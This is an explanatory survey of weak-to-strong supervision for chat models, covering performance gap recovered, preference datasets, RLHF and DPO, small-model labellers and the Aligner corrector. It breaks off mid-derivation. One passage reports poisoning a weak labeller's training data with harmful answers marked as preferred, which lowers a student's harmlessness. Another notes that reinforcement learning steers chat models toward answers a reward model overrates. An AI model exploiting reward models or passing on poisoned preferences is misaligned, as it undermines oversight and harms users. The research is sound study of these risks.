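# Weak models supervising the helpfulness and harmlessness of stronger chat models

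## How a weaker model can supervise a stronger chat model

Weak-to-strong supervision trains a capable language model, the strong student, on judgments or answers from a less capable and usually smaller one, the weak supervisor. For chat models, the supervision covers helpfulness, which is how well an answer serves the user's request, and harmlessness, which is how far it avoids toxic or dangerous content. Researchers use a small model tuned for these qualities to label, correct or write answers for a larger model, then measure how much of either quality the larger model gains.

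In these experiments, the small model stands in for a human rater, even though the large model could usually produce better labels itself. Companies train chat assistants largely on human ratings, which works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a study from OpenAI, gives the example of a future assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code. No rater could reliably judge whether that code does what the user wanted or is safe to run. An experiment on that situation is hard to score because nobody has the right answers. If a small model replaces the human and an ordinary large model replaces the future system, researchers can count the mistakes because they already have the right answers.

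Training pushes the student to reproduce its supervisor's labels, including the mistakes, so it isn't obvious that the student should ever do better than its supervisor. The hope is that a large model has already learned from its pretraining text what a good answer looks like, and that weak labels only have to bring out that knowledge. Burns and colleagues call it weak-to-strong generalization when a student outperforms its supervisor.

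They also list two ways the analogy fails, both of which probably make the results look better than they should. A future system trained on human writing will be very good at predicting human judgments, including the errors, whereas today's large models haven't had to learn to predict a small model's errors. Today's pretraining text also contains examples of people doing the test tasks well. There would be no such examples of superhuman skill, so it might be harder to draw out.

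### The protocol and the recovered gap

The usual experiment runs like this:

1. Split a dataset with human labels in two. Train the weak model on the first half, using the human labels.
2. Run the weak model on the second half and record its predictions. These weak labels are often "soft", for instance a 70% probability that answer A is better than answer B.
3. Train the strong model on the second half with the weak labels only. The human labels for that half stay out of its sight.
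4. Train another copy of the strong model on human labels. Its performance is the strong ceiling.
5. Test the weak supervisor, the student and the ceiling model on fresh examples with human labels.

Burns and colleagues condensed the outcome into one number, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

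In a hypothetical case, the weak supervisor is right on 60% of test examples, the ceiling model on 80% and the student on 65%. The student has closed 5 points of the 20-point gap, so the PGR is 0.25, or 25%. A PGR of 0 means that the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that training on weak labels worked as well as training on human ones.

The ratio is unreliable when the gap is small. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran the protocol on human comparisons of chat answers, with supervisors of 1 to 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size) and students of 8 billion. One student beat its supervisor by 0.82 percentage points and had a PGR of about 1,000%, because the ceiling was less than a tenth of a point above the supervisor. For closely matched models, a PGR is therefore close to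 meaningless without the three accuracies used to calculate it.

Le and colleagues found a second weakness: experimenters usually train and test on the same dataset. A student trained on weak harmlessness labels for one set of conversations beat its supervisor by 3.09 points on held-out conversations from that set. On RAIL, a different harmlessness dataset, its advantage was zero.

### Choosing, rewriting and writing

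A weak model can supervise chat answers in several ways, which differ in how much of its own text reaches the student.

A weak model can supervise a stronger one by reading two answers to the same prompt and marking the better one, which produces a labelled preference pair. The answers may come from any model, including the strong student, so the student learns only the supervisor's preferences and not its clumsy prose.

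A weaker model can supervise a stronger chat model by rewriting its answers. A corrector reads a prompt and another model's answer, then writes an improved version. The model that wrote the original answer is called the upstream model. A developer can send the corrected answer straight to the user and leave the upstream model's weights unchanged, or collect corrected answers and train a stronger model on them.

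The weak model can also write the whole answer itself, and the strong model trains on the result. This is the hardest option for the weak model, since judging an answer is often easier than writing one, and it gives the strong model the most flaws to imitate.

### Why chat answers are hard to label

A request for help with a letter to a landlord has many decent replies and no single correct one, unlike a chess puzzle or a yes-or-no question about a passage. Researchers therefore usually show annotators two replies and ask which is better. Most experiments on weak supervision of chat models draw on a few public collections of these comparisons.

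The oldest dataset is HH-RLHF, from the AI company Anthropic. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*) had crowdworkers hold open-ended conversations with models, mostly ones with 52 billion parameters, and pick one of two replies at each turn. For helpfulness, the workers picked the better reply. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model and picked the *more harmful* reply, so those conversations tend to become more harmful as they go on. The researchers later regretted this as a way to teach good behaviour. The dataset has roughly 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons.

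For *BeaverTails*, a Peking University dataset, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) used Alpaca-7B, a small open model, to answer prompts written to elicit bad behaviour. Annotators then marked each question-and-answer pair as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm. The larger release holds about 334,000 of these annotations on some 100,000 distinct pairs. Annotators also ranked the answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, which yielded about 362,000 comparisons on each.

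*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), the sibling project, widened the list to 19 harm categories, added three grades of severity, and labelled 265,000 question-and-answer pairs. Its 166,800 preference records include separate verdicts on helpfulness and harmlessness, as well as single verdicts that trade one off against the other. Humans and AI models annotated the data jointly, so scoring a student against these labels does not compare it with purely human judgment.

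People often disagree about which of two responses is better. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. In BeaverTails, the same workforce labelled responses as safe or unsafe and also compared them. Its annotators agreed with each other on 82% of the safety labels, but on only 62% of helpfulness comparisons and 61% of harmlessness comparisons. Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in their survey *AI Alignment*, point to annotators' varied cultural backgrounds as one source of such inconsistency, and doubt that a single reward model can capture the values of a diverse society. This disagreement limits what any experiment can show, because if people agree on little more than 60% of pairs, even a perfect student will look mediocre when scored against one person's choices.

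The other difficulty is that helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict. The BeaverTails paper gives the example of a user who asks how to make methamphetamine. A detailed, accurate recipe is helpful by the dataset's definition but extremely harmful. Bai and colleagues found that preference models trained mainly on one quality scored far *below* chance on the other. A supervisor that has learned only helpfulness therefore tends to favour the wrong answer on provocative prompts. Training on both kinds of data largely fixed this, but larger models handled the mixture better than small ones, which is a disadvantage for weak supervision because the supervisor is small by design.

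### From labels to a trained chat model

The simplest way to use supervision is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the student to reproduce given answers word by word. SFT can directly use corrected answers or answers written by the weak model. Learning from preference pairs takes more than SFT, and the standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

RLHF usually starts from a model that has been through SFT. The developer collects preference pairs and fits a reward model, a network that gives any prompt and answer a single number. The fitting rests on the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical rule for paired contests, under which the chance that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their scores:

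$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y_w* the preferred answer, *y_l* the rejected one and *r* the reward model's score. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and 𝔼 is the average over the dataset. The loss shrinks as the preferred answer's score rises above the rejected one's. With soft weak labels, the loss includes both possible orderings, each weighted by the probability the supervisor assigned to it.

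The chat model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the chat model towards answers that score well. A penalty keeps the chat model close to its starting point, because the reward model is accurate only on answers like those it was trained on.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets rid of the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the best possible chat model under "reward minus penalty" has a known mathematical form. Turned around, that form expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities:

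$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The chat model is π, its frozen starting copy is π_ref, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The term *Z* is hopeless to compute, but it depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so *Z* cancels, and what remains is a loss on the chat model itself:

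$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

In words, training makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to where the model began.

Neither loss depends on who decided which answer won. When an AI model decides, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), and it goes back to Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022). A statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes the change as replacing the human probability of preferring an answer with an AI proxy. This raises the questions of how closely the proxy matches human preferences and how its bias affects the model trained on it. Weak-to-strong experiments raise the same questions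 with a deliberately poor proxy.

In ordinary RLAIF, a stronger model supervises a weaker one. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) used the large version of Google's PaLM 2 to label pairs of responses for training the extra-small version. On helpful dialogue, human evaluators preferred the resulting model to the baseline, the fine-tuned model from which reinforcement learning had started, 63% of the time, compared with 64% for a model trained on human labels. For harmless dialogue the researchers trained separate models, and the one trained on AI labels gave harmless answers in 88% of cases, against 76% for the one trained on human labels. On summarization they also tried an extra-small labeller, the same size as the student, and the win rate over the baseline fell only to 68%, from 71% with the large labeller. So the labeller need not be larger than the student. The experiment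 did not test labellers smaller than the student, as weak-to-strong work does.

### Scoring the result

Human evaluators are slow and expensive, so many experiments use a reward model's score to judge whether training improved a chat model. Only differences between scores are meaningful. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred. Bai and colleagues found that differences in their reward models' scores predicted human choices well, but that the scores became unreliable once training had pushed them very high. Experimenters therefore often score with a separate, larger reward model that took no part in training, known as a gold reward model. Harm can also be scored with a cost model, which Ji, Hong and colleagues fit so that zero marks the border between safe and unsafe.

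The alternative is a judge model, a general-purpose language model prompted to compare two answers. Lee and colleagues used one as their labeller. They gave it instructions, the conversation and both answers, and read off the probabilities it assigned to "1" and "2" as its next word. They repeated the comparison with the answers swapped and averaged the two results, because the order of the answers sways judge models, especially small ones.

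### OpenAI's 2023 result on chat preferences

Burns and colleagues tested weak supervision on 22 language-classification tasks, on chess puzzles, and on the private comparison data behind ChatGPT's reward models. All the models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used millions of times more pretraining compute than the smallest. The student models outperformed their supervisors in almost every setting, but the margins varied widely.

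| Task | Gap recovered by plain training on weak labels |
|---|---|
| Language classification | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors; often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors; over 40% at best, when the two models were close in size |
| Chat preferences | About 10%; almost never over 20% |

Chat preferences, the task nearest to real alignment training, had the worst results. An auxiliary confidence loss raised language classification to nearly 80% but did not solve the problem for preferences, and training through intermediate models helped on chess but not on reward modelling. Letting the student first train on the text of the answers, without any preferences attached, added some 10 to 20 points. Stopping training at the ideal moment brought the total to 30 to 40%, but finding that moment required the true labels, so this was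 useful only for diagnosis. It showed that students with much weaker supervisors were overfitting to the supervisors' errors before they had gone through the data once. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models, and left open why preferences had done so much worse than classification.

The 10% figure is out of date. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which used a pair of small open models and a public dataset of chat preferences. Two of the researchers spent a week tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. It is unclear whether this result carries over to large models, because one of the agents' methods brought no significant gain when the team tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training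 system.

Burns and colleagues trained a reward model but did not use it to train a chat model, so their study did not test how a chat model behaves after training on a weak model's preferences. A reward model that picks the preferred answer fairly accurately on a fixed test set can still be a poor training signal, because reinforcement learning steers the chat model towards answers that the reward model overrates.

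## A 125-million-parameter model labels preference pairs

Burns and colleagues stopped after training a reward model. Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, trained chat models on a weak model's preferences and scored the answers those chat models wrote. Their weak supervisor was OPT-125M, the smallest of the open OPT models that Meta released in 2022. It has 125 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as their largest student, OPT-13B. Tao and Li concluded that its labels worked as well as human labels, and sometimes better. The claim that they worked as well mostly holds up on the main dataset, though this may be due more to the dataset than to the small model's judgment.

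### How OPT-125M labels a pair

Tao and Li filtered HH-RLHF by length, which left about 100,000 training pairs, and divided these into two parts. They kept the human labels on one part and hid them on the other. Then they did the following:

1. Fine-tune OPT-125M on the preferred answers in the labelled part, then train it with DPO on the labelled pairs.
2. Use it to score both answers in every unlabelled pair.
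3. Mark the higher-scoring answer as better.
4. Fine-tune the student on the answers marked as better, then train it with DPO on the newly labelled pairs.

They also trained a second copy of each student on the same pairs with the original human labels, so the two copies differ only in where their labels came from.

The score in step 2 is the DPO implicit reward. A model that has been through DPO can serve as a reward model, because the training leaves a trace in its probabilities:

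$$r_w(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_w^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here π_w is OPT-125M after DPO and π_w^SFT is the same model just before DPO. The reward measures how much more likely DPO made the answer. The *Z* term cancels, as it does in the DPO loss.

In a made-up example with β at 0.1, the value Tao and Li used, DPO raises the log-probability of answer A from −42 to −40, so A's reward is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. Answer B goes from −29.5 to −30, for a reward of −0.05. A wins because its reward is higher, even though the model is still about 22,000 times more likely to write B. Dividing by the earlier probability matters because a long answer always has a low probability, so comparing raw probabilities would mostly favor short answers. The margin of 0.25 corresponds to only a 56% chance that A is better, but Tao and Li recorded only which answer won, not the margin.

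### Weak labels against human labels

The gold reward model was a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model fine-tuned on Unified-Feedback, a pool of public preference datasets. By its scores, OPT-1.3B averaged 4.84 after training on weak labels and 4.63 after training on human labels, while Mistral-7B averaged 7.90 and 7.19. Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B also did better with weak labels, and across the OPT students, from 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, weak labels matched or beat human ones. Larger students scored higher when trained on the same weak labels, so the labeller's size did not cap the student's performance. The ordering was the same with two other gold reward models and on a second task, summarizing Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. Even when Tao and Li trained the labeller on only a sixteenth of the data, its student came close to the one trained on human labels.

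It is much less clear whether weak labels are better than human labels. Tao and Li repeated the OPT-1.3B experiment with five random divisions of the data and got averages of 4.81 for weak labels and 4.67 for human labels. They report variances between runs of 0.12 and 0.14, or standard deviations of about 0.35, which is more than twice the gap. Results on OPT-1.3B were also mixed for two other small labellers, with Pythia-160M's labels doing better than human labels (4.87) and GPT-Neo-125M's doing worse (4.55).

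GPT-4 also rated the two copies about equally. When Tao and Li had it compare them for five students on 100 random test prompts, the weakly supervised copy won close to half the time in every case. A sample of 100 has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so a modest advantage either way could have gone undetected. But if reward points kept their Bradley–Terry meaning, Mistral-7B's lead of 0.71 should have won it about two-thirds of the comparisons, rather than about half.

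Tao and Li also looked for signs that the student was copying its teacher's faults. For each test prompt, they measured how closely each model's answer resembled the one humans had preferred. The weakly supervised student's similarity scores matched the human-labelled student's (R² of 0.58) more closely than OPT-125M's (0.49), which they interpreted as the student going beyond its teacher. This is thin evidence, because two students with the same size and pretraining would probably resemble each other more than either resembles a model a tenth as large, whatever the labels.

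### Does a bigger labeller help?

In another comparison, OPT-1.3B learned from labels by OPT-125M, another OPT-1.3B, Llama-3-8B or GPT-4. The students of the first three labellers performed almost equally well, and the one trained on OPT-125M's labels outperformed the one trained on GPT-4's. Tao and Li concluded that the supervisor's size has little effect.

The GPT-4 result is weak support for that. The other three labellers had trained on human preferences from HH-RLHF, whereas GPT-4 got only a prompt and had to guess what these crowdworkers liked. The comparison is therefore between trained and untrained labellers as much as between small and large ones. A later test does suggest that GPT-4o, its successor, wasn't very good at this task either. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, had GPT-4o score the answers in HH-RLHF and reversed the human label wherever it disagreed. A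 Llama-3-8B model trained on the revised labels scored 5.77 on their gold reward model, compared with 6.00 when trained on the original labels.

*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026) provides better evidence on size, because it compares labellers of four sizes from the Qwen2.5 family, all trained in the same way. A fourteenfold increase in parameters, from 0.5 to 7 billion, raised agreement with human labels from 63.5% to 67.1% on harmlessness and from 63.2% to 67.2% on helpfulness. Size therefore helps only a little, at least when the target is a set of labels on which people themselves often disagree.

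### Labels that contradicted the humans

OPT-125M's labels matched the human ones on 60.6% of pairs. That is poor compared with the 50% expected from random guessing, which makes the good results surprising. To investigate, Tao and Li separated the weak labels that matched the human ones from those that contradicted them, and trained a fresh OPT-1.3B on each set. They then repeated this with labels made by reversing the human label on a random 39.4% of pairs.

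| Training labels | Agreement with humans | Average gold reward of answers marked better | Average lead over answers marked worse | Student's gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, all pairs | 100% | 5.77 | 1.52 | 4.63 |
| Weak, all pairs | 60.6% | 5.63 | 1.23 | 4.84 |
| Weak, matching only | 100% | 5.93 | 2.27 | 4.78 |
| Weak, contradicting only | 0% | 5.17 | −0.36 | 4.01 |
| Human, with a random 39.4% reversed | 60.6% | about 5.16 | about 0.32 | 3.91 |
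| Human, a random 60.6% of pairs | 100% | about 5.77 | about 1.52 | 4.57 |
| Human, a random 39.4% of pairs, all reversed | 0% | about 4.23 | about −1.52 | 1.53 |

The approximate figures follow from the averages for the full human-labelled set. Before any training, OPT-1.3B scored about 2.2.

The weak labels and the labels with random reversals both agree with human labels 60.6% of the time, but the students trained on them scored almost a point apart. OPT-125M disagrees with humans mainly on pairs where the two answers are about equally good and is fairly reliable when one is clearly better, whereas random reversals affect clear and unclear pairs alike. As a result, the answers OPT-125M preferred scored 1.23 points higher than the ones it rejected, nearly four times the gap under random noise. The agreement rate doesn't reflect this difference because it counts every pair equally.

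GPT-4's behaviour fits the same explanation. Tao and Li asked it ten times which answer was better for each of 100 pairs where the weak and human labels matched and 100 where they didn't. The more popular answer received an average share of 0.84 of the votes when the labels matched and 0.66 when they differed. Choosing at random would give an average of about 0.62, since ten random votes seldom split evenly, so GPT-4 was close to guessing on the pairs where the labels differed.

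Tao and Li go further and conclude from the disagreements that the weak model can surpass human judgment. The gold reward model preferred the weak model's choice in 44.3% of them, and GPT-4 did in 46%. In one case, a question about which vegetables offer the most health benefits, the human annotator preferred a reply that only asked for clarification, while OPT-125M preferred one that named kale, broccoli, cauliflower and cabbage. The human's choice is hard to defend there. But random choices would also be preferred about half the time, and both judges preferred the human's choice in most of the disagreements. Over the whole dataset, the human labels picked out better answers by the gold model's own scores, with a lead over the rejected answers of 1.52 points, against 1.23 for the weak model's labels. Noisy human labels can explain why the two students came out about equal, but not why the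 weakly supervised one would come out ahead, which is another reason not to read much into its 0.21-point advantage.

### How much comes from copying good answers

Training the student only on weak labels that disagreed with the human labels still raised its score by 1.79 points, compared with 2.61 points for training on all the weak labels. It is therefore unclear whether the labels matter.

The source of the answers explains a good part of it. Most of the HH-RLHF answers came from Anthropic models with 52 billion parameters, forty times the size of OPT-1.3B. In the disputed pairs, the answers OPT-125M chose averaged 5.17 on the gold reward model and the ones it rejected averaged 5.53, both far above the 2.2 that OPT-1.3B scored before training. SFT trains the student to reproduce the answer the label picks, so on these pairs either answer would have taught it to write better.

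A student that stopped after SFT would show how much of the gain this accounts for, but Tao and Li did not report one. They did report students that skipped SFT and went straight to DPO:

| Training of OPT-1.3B | Weak labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 3.83 | 3.77 |
| SFT, then DPO | 4.84 | 4.63 |

With weak labels, DPO alone gained 1.61 points, and running SFT before DPO raised the gain to 2.61. SFT alone might have gained more than that one-point difference, because the effects of the two stages partly overlap.

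The direction of the labels does matter when one answer is clearly better. The student trained only on randomly chosen, reversed labels ended at 1.53, below its starting score. It presumably also went through SFT, on answers that averaged 4.23, so DPO must have more than undone any gain from SFT. The most likely explanation is that SFT supplied most of the 1.79 points on the disputed pairs, where the two answers were so similar in quality that pushing towards the wrong one did little harm.

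*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general reason to expect this. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO and varied the quality of the preferred and rejected answers separately. When the preferred answer was always the best one, the score on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general conversation, stayed between 33.6 and 36.5 as the quality of the rejected answer changed. When the rejected answer was always the worst one, improving the preferred answer raised the score from 25.8 to 36.5. They also proved that one form of DPO, in which the preferred answers stay fixed and the model keeps writing the rejected ones itself, nearly reduces to SFT on the preferred answers. In their experiment, the two methods scored 37.6 and 35.8.

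Tao and Li's figures fit this pattern quite well. The answers preferred by the weak labels that contradicted humans and by the randomly damaged human labels had almost the same average quality (5.17 and about 5.16), and the resulting students scored 4.01 and 3.91. The preferred answers in the full sets of weak and human labels also differed by only 0.14 in quality, so the students trained on them should perform about equally well. The fully reversed set is the exception, as it did more damage than the quality of its preferred answers would predict.

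This weakens the analogy with humans supervising a superhuman system. OPT-125M only chose between answers that a much larger model had already written, so it never had to write examples of good answers for a 13-billion-parameter model. Humans supervising a superhuman system would have no stronger author available to write the answers.

### Are the human labels a fair standard?

Tao and Li present their result as a challenge to Burns and colleagues, who had found a clear gap between weak and human labels. They argue that accuracy on a preference test set is "a questionable metric" because human preferences are so noisy, and that researchers should instead score what the trained model writes.

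The labels in HH-RLHF do contain noise. Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024) checked a sample of the pairs by hand in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, which Tao and Li co-wrote. Some labels were mistakes. In one conversation about dates, the user asks for activities other than board games, and the annotator preferred the answer about board games. More often, the annotators had applied different standards. Among the pairs with low agreement, the researchers attributed 37% to different thresholds for the same criterion, 29% to different criteria and 28% to subjective questions. The original annotators also couldn't mark both answers as bad, so they had to pick one even when both gave harmful advice.

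Other work suggests that HH-RLHF is worse than most datasets in this respect. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) added label errors to several preference datasets and found that reward models lost confidence faster on HH-RLHF than on most of the others, which hints that its labels already contained more errors. HH-RLHF also has many more pairs of similar answers. The contractors in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, agreed with one another 73% to 77% of the time, while Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers 63% of the time. Pay may have contributed to the difference. Bai and colleagues note that most of their regular comparison data came from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who were paid per task, which encouraged quick conversations.

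To estimate roughly how this noise affects the 60.6%, suppose that every pair has a truly better answer, that two people agree 63% of the time, and that all mistakes are independent. Each person is then right about 75% of the time, and a model that agrees with one person's label on 60.6% of pairs is right about 71% of the time. Mistakes surely aren't independent, since close calls are hard for everybody, but the agreement rate clearly understates OPT-125M's accuracy.

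Many pairs may not have a better answer. In *RRHF* (2023), which proposes a simpler alternative to RLHF, reviewers compared answers to HH-RLHF prompts. On the 30 pairs used to check consistency, they gave the same verdict 57.7% of the time but did not contradict each other 84.4% of the time, which implies that much of the disagreement involved near-ties. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators' responses often don't record a real preference. For such pairs, neither the human label nor the weak model's label is correct, and it means little that the two are equally useful for training.

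So Tao and Li are right that low agreement with these labels does not prove that the supervision is bad. But their preferred measure has a similar problem, because the gold reward model also learned from preference labels, and its scores favoured the humans' choices where the two labellers disagreed. Noise in the human labels also makes the human baseline easier to match. Yeh and Li in effect tested this with a committee of six public reward models, reversing any human label that most of them contradicted. On HH-RLHF, the trained model's gold reward rose from 6.00 to 7.01. The scorer was also a reward model, which gave the committee an advantage, but the same procedure lowered the reward on all three other datasets they tried, including a fall from 6.32 to 3.18 on PKU-SafeRLHF. Matching the HH-RLHF crowdworkers is therefore a fairly low bar, and a labeller that does so might not match more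 careful annotators.

### A 2026 replication with newer models

Afzali and colleagues reran the method in 2026 with the OPT family and with Qwen2.5, where a 0.5-billion-parameter model labelled pairs for students of up to 14 billion. They trained the labeller on 30% of the human-labelled data. They also measured how often the finished model's answer gets a higher gold reward than the answer from the same model after SFT only, which partly makes up for the missing SFT baseline. A rate above 50% is a gain from the preference stage.

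| Dataset and student family (average of four sizes) | Human labels | Weak labels |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, OPT | 59.9% | 61.2% |
| HH-RLHF, Qwen2.5 | 67.3% | 68.1% |
| TL;DR, OPT | 55.2% | 50.0% |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 | 58.1% | 58.7% |

On chat data, weak labels still perform about as well as human labels, and DPO on weak labels improves on SFT alone. But the exceptions conflict with Tao and Li's results. OPT students gained nothing from weak labels on TL;DR, where Tao and Li had reported a win at every size. On HH-RLHF, the main pairing in their paper, OPT-125M supervising OPT-1.3B, now scored 66.7%, compared with 71.5% for human labels. Afzali and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so small differences in either direction are unreliable. They also report the score for OPT-1.3B with human labels on HH-RLHF as 71.5% in one comparison and 64.4% in another.

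Their version of Tao and Li's labeller also performed strangely badly. With OPT-125M, it matched human labels on only 52.1% of HH-RLHF pairs, barely better than chance. In one passage, they describe it as comparing raw likelihoods without dividing by the earlier model's, which might explain the poor result, although their appendix gives the correct formula. If the students did train on these labels, near-random labels worked as well as human ones on this dataset.

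Afzali and colleagues got better labels by giving the small model an output that produces a single score and training it like an ordinary reward model. OPT-125M then agreed with humans on 63.8% of the combined data, or 69.1% on harmlessness and 64.2% on helpfulness when they trained it on each separately. They also kept the margins that Tao and Li had thrown away and multiplied each pair's loss by the labeller's confidence:

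$$C = 2\,\sigma\big(s(x,y^+) - s(x,y^-)\big) - 1$$

Here *s* is the labeller's score, *y⁺* the answer it prefers and *y⁻* the other. A margin of 0.25 gives a weight of 0.12, so near-ties hardly count. With this weighting, the averages on HH-RLHF rose to 64.8% for OPT and 73.1% for Qwen2.5, several points higher than with human labels.

Part of this apparent improvement over human labelling probably comes from giving less weight to ambiguous pairs, which would help with human labels too. The students trained on human labels learned from every pair at full weight, including near-ties. Tao and Li's results suggest that filtering pairs helps human labels. A student trained on human labels only for pairs where OPT-125M agreed with them scored 4.78, compared with 4.57 for a student trained on the same number of human labels for random pairs.

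A weak labeller also passes on the effects of bad training data to its student. Afzali and colleagues mixed harmful answers, marked as preferred, into the human preference data used to train their 0.5-billion-parameter labeller. As the poisoned share rose from 5% to 20%, the harmlessness score of a 7-billion-parameter student trained on the labeller's unweighted labels fell from 70.1% to 62.2%. Weighting the labels by confidence only partly prevented this drop.

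The method did worst when the student wrote the answers itself. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student produced fresh pairs of answers throughout training, and the weak model labelled them. On HH-RLHF, the student beat its SFT version only 56.3% of the time, or 55.1% with confidence weighting. It won 85.3% of the time when the labels came from a ready-made reward model about the same size as the weak labeller. On TL;DR, the weakly supervised students won less than 50% of the time, so training had made them worse. Afzali and colleagues attribute the poor results to the labeller's training data, a fixed set of older answers that looked quite different from the student's new ones.

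## Aligner: a small model rewrites a stronger model's answers

When a labeller has to choose between two bad answers, the student learns from a bad answer, whereas a corrector can write a better one. *Aligner* (Ji, Chen et al., 2024) trained correctors of 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters to rewrite the answers of 11 chat models, including GPT-4. The correctors work only with text, so they don't need access to the chat models' weights. On average, the rewritten answers were more helpful and more harmless than the originals. Calling the correctors weak supervisors is questionable, though, because GPT-4 wrote more than half of the corrections they learned from.

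### From first draft to corrected answer

The corrector receives the question, the upstream model's complete answer, and an instruction to make the answer more helpful and harmless. It then writes an entire new answer. It cannot edit the original directly, so to keep a sentence it has to write it out again.

The output can therefore range from an exact copy to a completely new answer. Suppose a user asks how to deal with a neighbour's loud music, and the upstream model writes: "Talk to your neighbour first and say which hours are the problem. If that fails, keep a log and complain to the landlord. You could also cut the cable to the speakers."

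- **Copying** returns all 32 words, and the advice to commit vandalism reaches the user.
- **Light editing** changes only the end, to "You could also ask the council about noise rules." Five words differ from the draft.
- **Full rewriting** drops the draft and starts again, perhaps with a paragraph about staying calm and respecting other people's property. This is safe, but the useful advice about the log and the landlord may disappear.

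Light editing is best here because only the last sentence of the draft is about sabotage. Without that sentence, copying the draft would have been right. If the whole draft had been about sabotage, it would have needed a full rewrite.

The paper's sample outputs cover much of this range. When a user asked about traumatizing someone, Alpaca-7B listed ways to hit them, and Aligner-7B replaced the whole list with a recommendation of respectful conversation. When Llama2-70B-Chat, Meta's largest chat model of 2023, refused to hand over a social security number, Aligner-7B kept most of the refusal and replaced the ending with advice on protecting personal data. Some edits made the answers worse. Llama2-70B-Chat sensibly congratulated a user who was proud of having built a shelf from odd parts. Aligner-13B copied the first few sentences of that reply, then added a long, barely grammatical one about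 helping people who don't know how to achieve their goals.

### Who wrote the training corrections

Each training example consists of a question, an original answer and a corrected answer. Ji and colleagues gathered 27,000 questions from public sources such as HH-RLHF and the ShareGPT collection of user conversations. Eight open models with 7 to 33 billion parameters, from the Alpaca, Vicuna and Llama 2 families, wrote the original answers. After correction and filtering, about 50,000 examples remained.

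GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat and human annotators wrote the corrections. The paper gives their contributions as 43%, 7% and 27%, which add up to only 77% because they are shares of the data before filtering. GPT-4 wrote about 56% of the corrections, humans 35% and Llama2-70B-Chat 9%.

The two AI editors were told to remove harmful content with as few changes as possible, add no new information, and leave harmless answers alone. The human annotators first wrote a harmless answer, then a final correction that was also meant to be helpful.

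This weakens the comparison with human oversight in much the same way as OPT-125M's reliance on a larger model's answers did. When Aligner-7B improves an answer by GPT-4, it is using some skill it learned by imitating GPT-4's own edits. OPT-125M at least learned what people prefer from human labels alone. People did write about a third of Aligner's corrections, though, and Aligner-7B is still much less capable than GPT-4. Ji and colleagues don't report results for a corrector trained only on the human-written corrections, which would have shown how much GPT-4's help mattered.

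### The training objective

The corrector learns by ordinary supervised fine-tuning, except that its input contains the original answer as well as the question. Ji and colleagues say this takes a change to one line of code. They justify the training objective with a bound on the loss of the combined system, which is the upstream model followed by the corrector.

Let *x* be a question, *y_o* the original answer in the training data and *y_c* its correction. The upstream model is π_θ and the corrector is μ_φ, where θ and φ stand for their weights. The probability that the combined system outputs *y_c* is

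$$\pi'(y_c\mid x) = \sum_{k} \mu_\phi(y_c\mid y_k, x)\,\pi_\theta(y_k\mid x)$$

The sum runs over every answer *y_k* that the upstream model could write. The final answer is *y_c* when the upstream model writes one of these answers and the corrector turns it into *y_c*, so each term is the product of two probabilities.

One of the possible answers is *y_o*. Probabilities are never negative, so throwing away every other term can only make the sum smaller:

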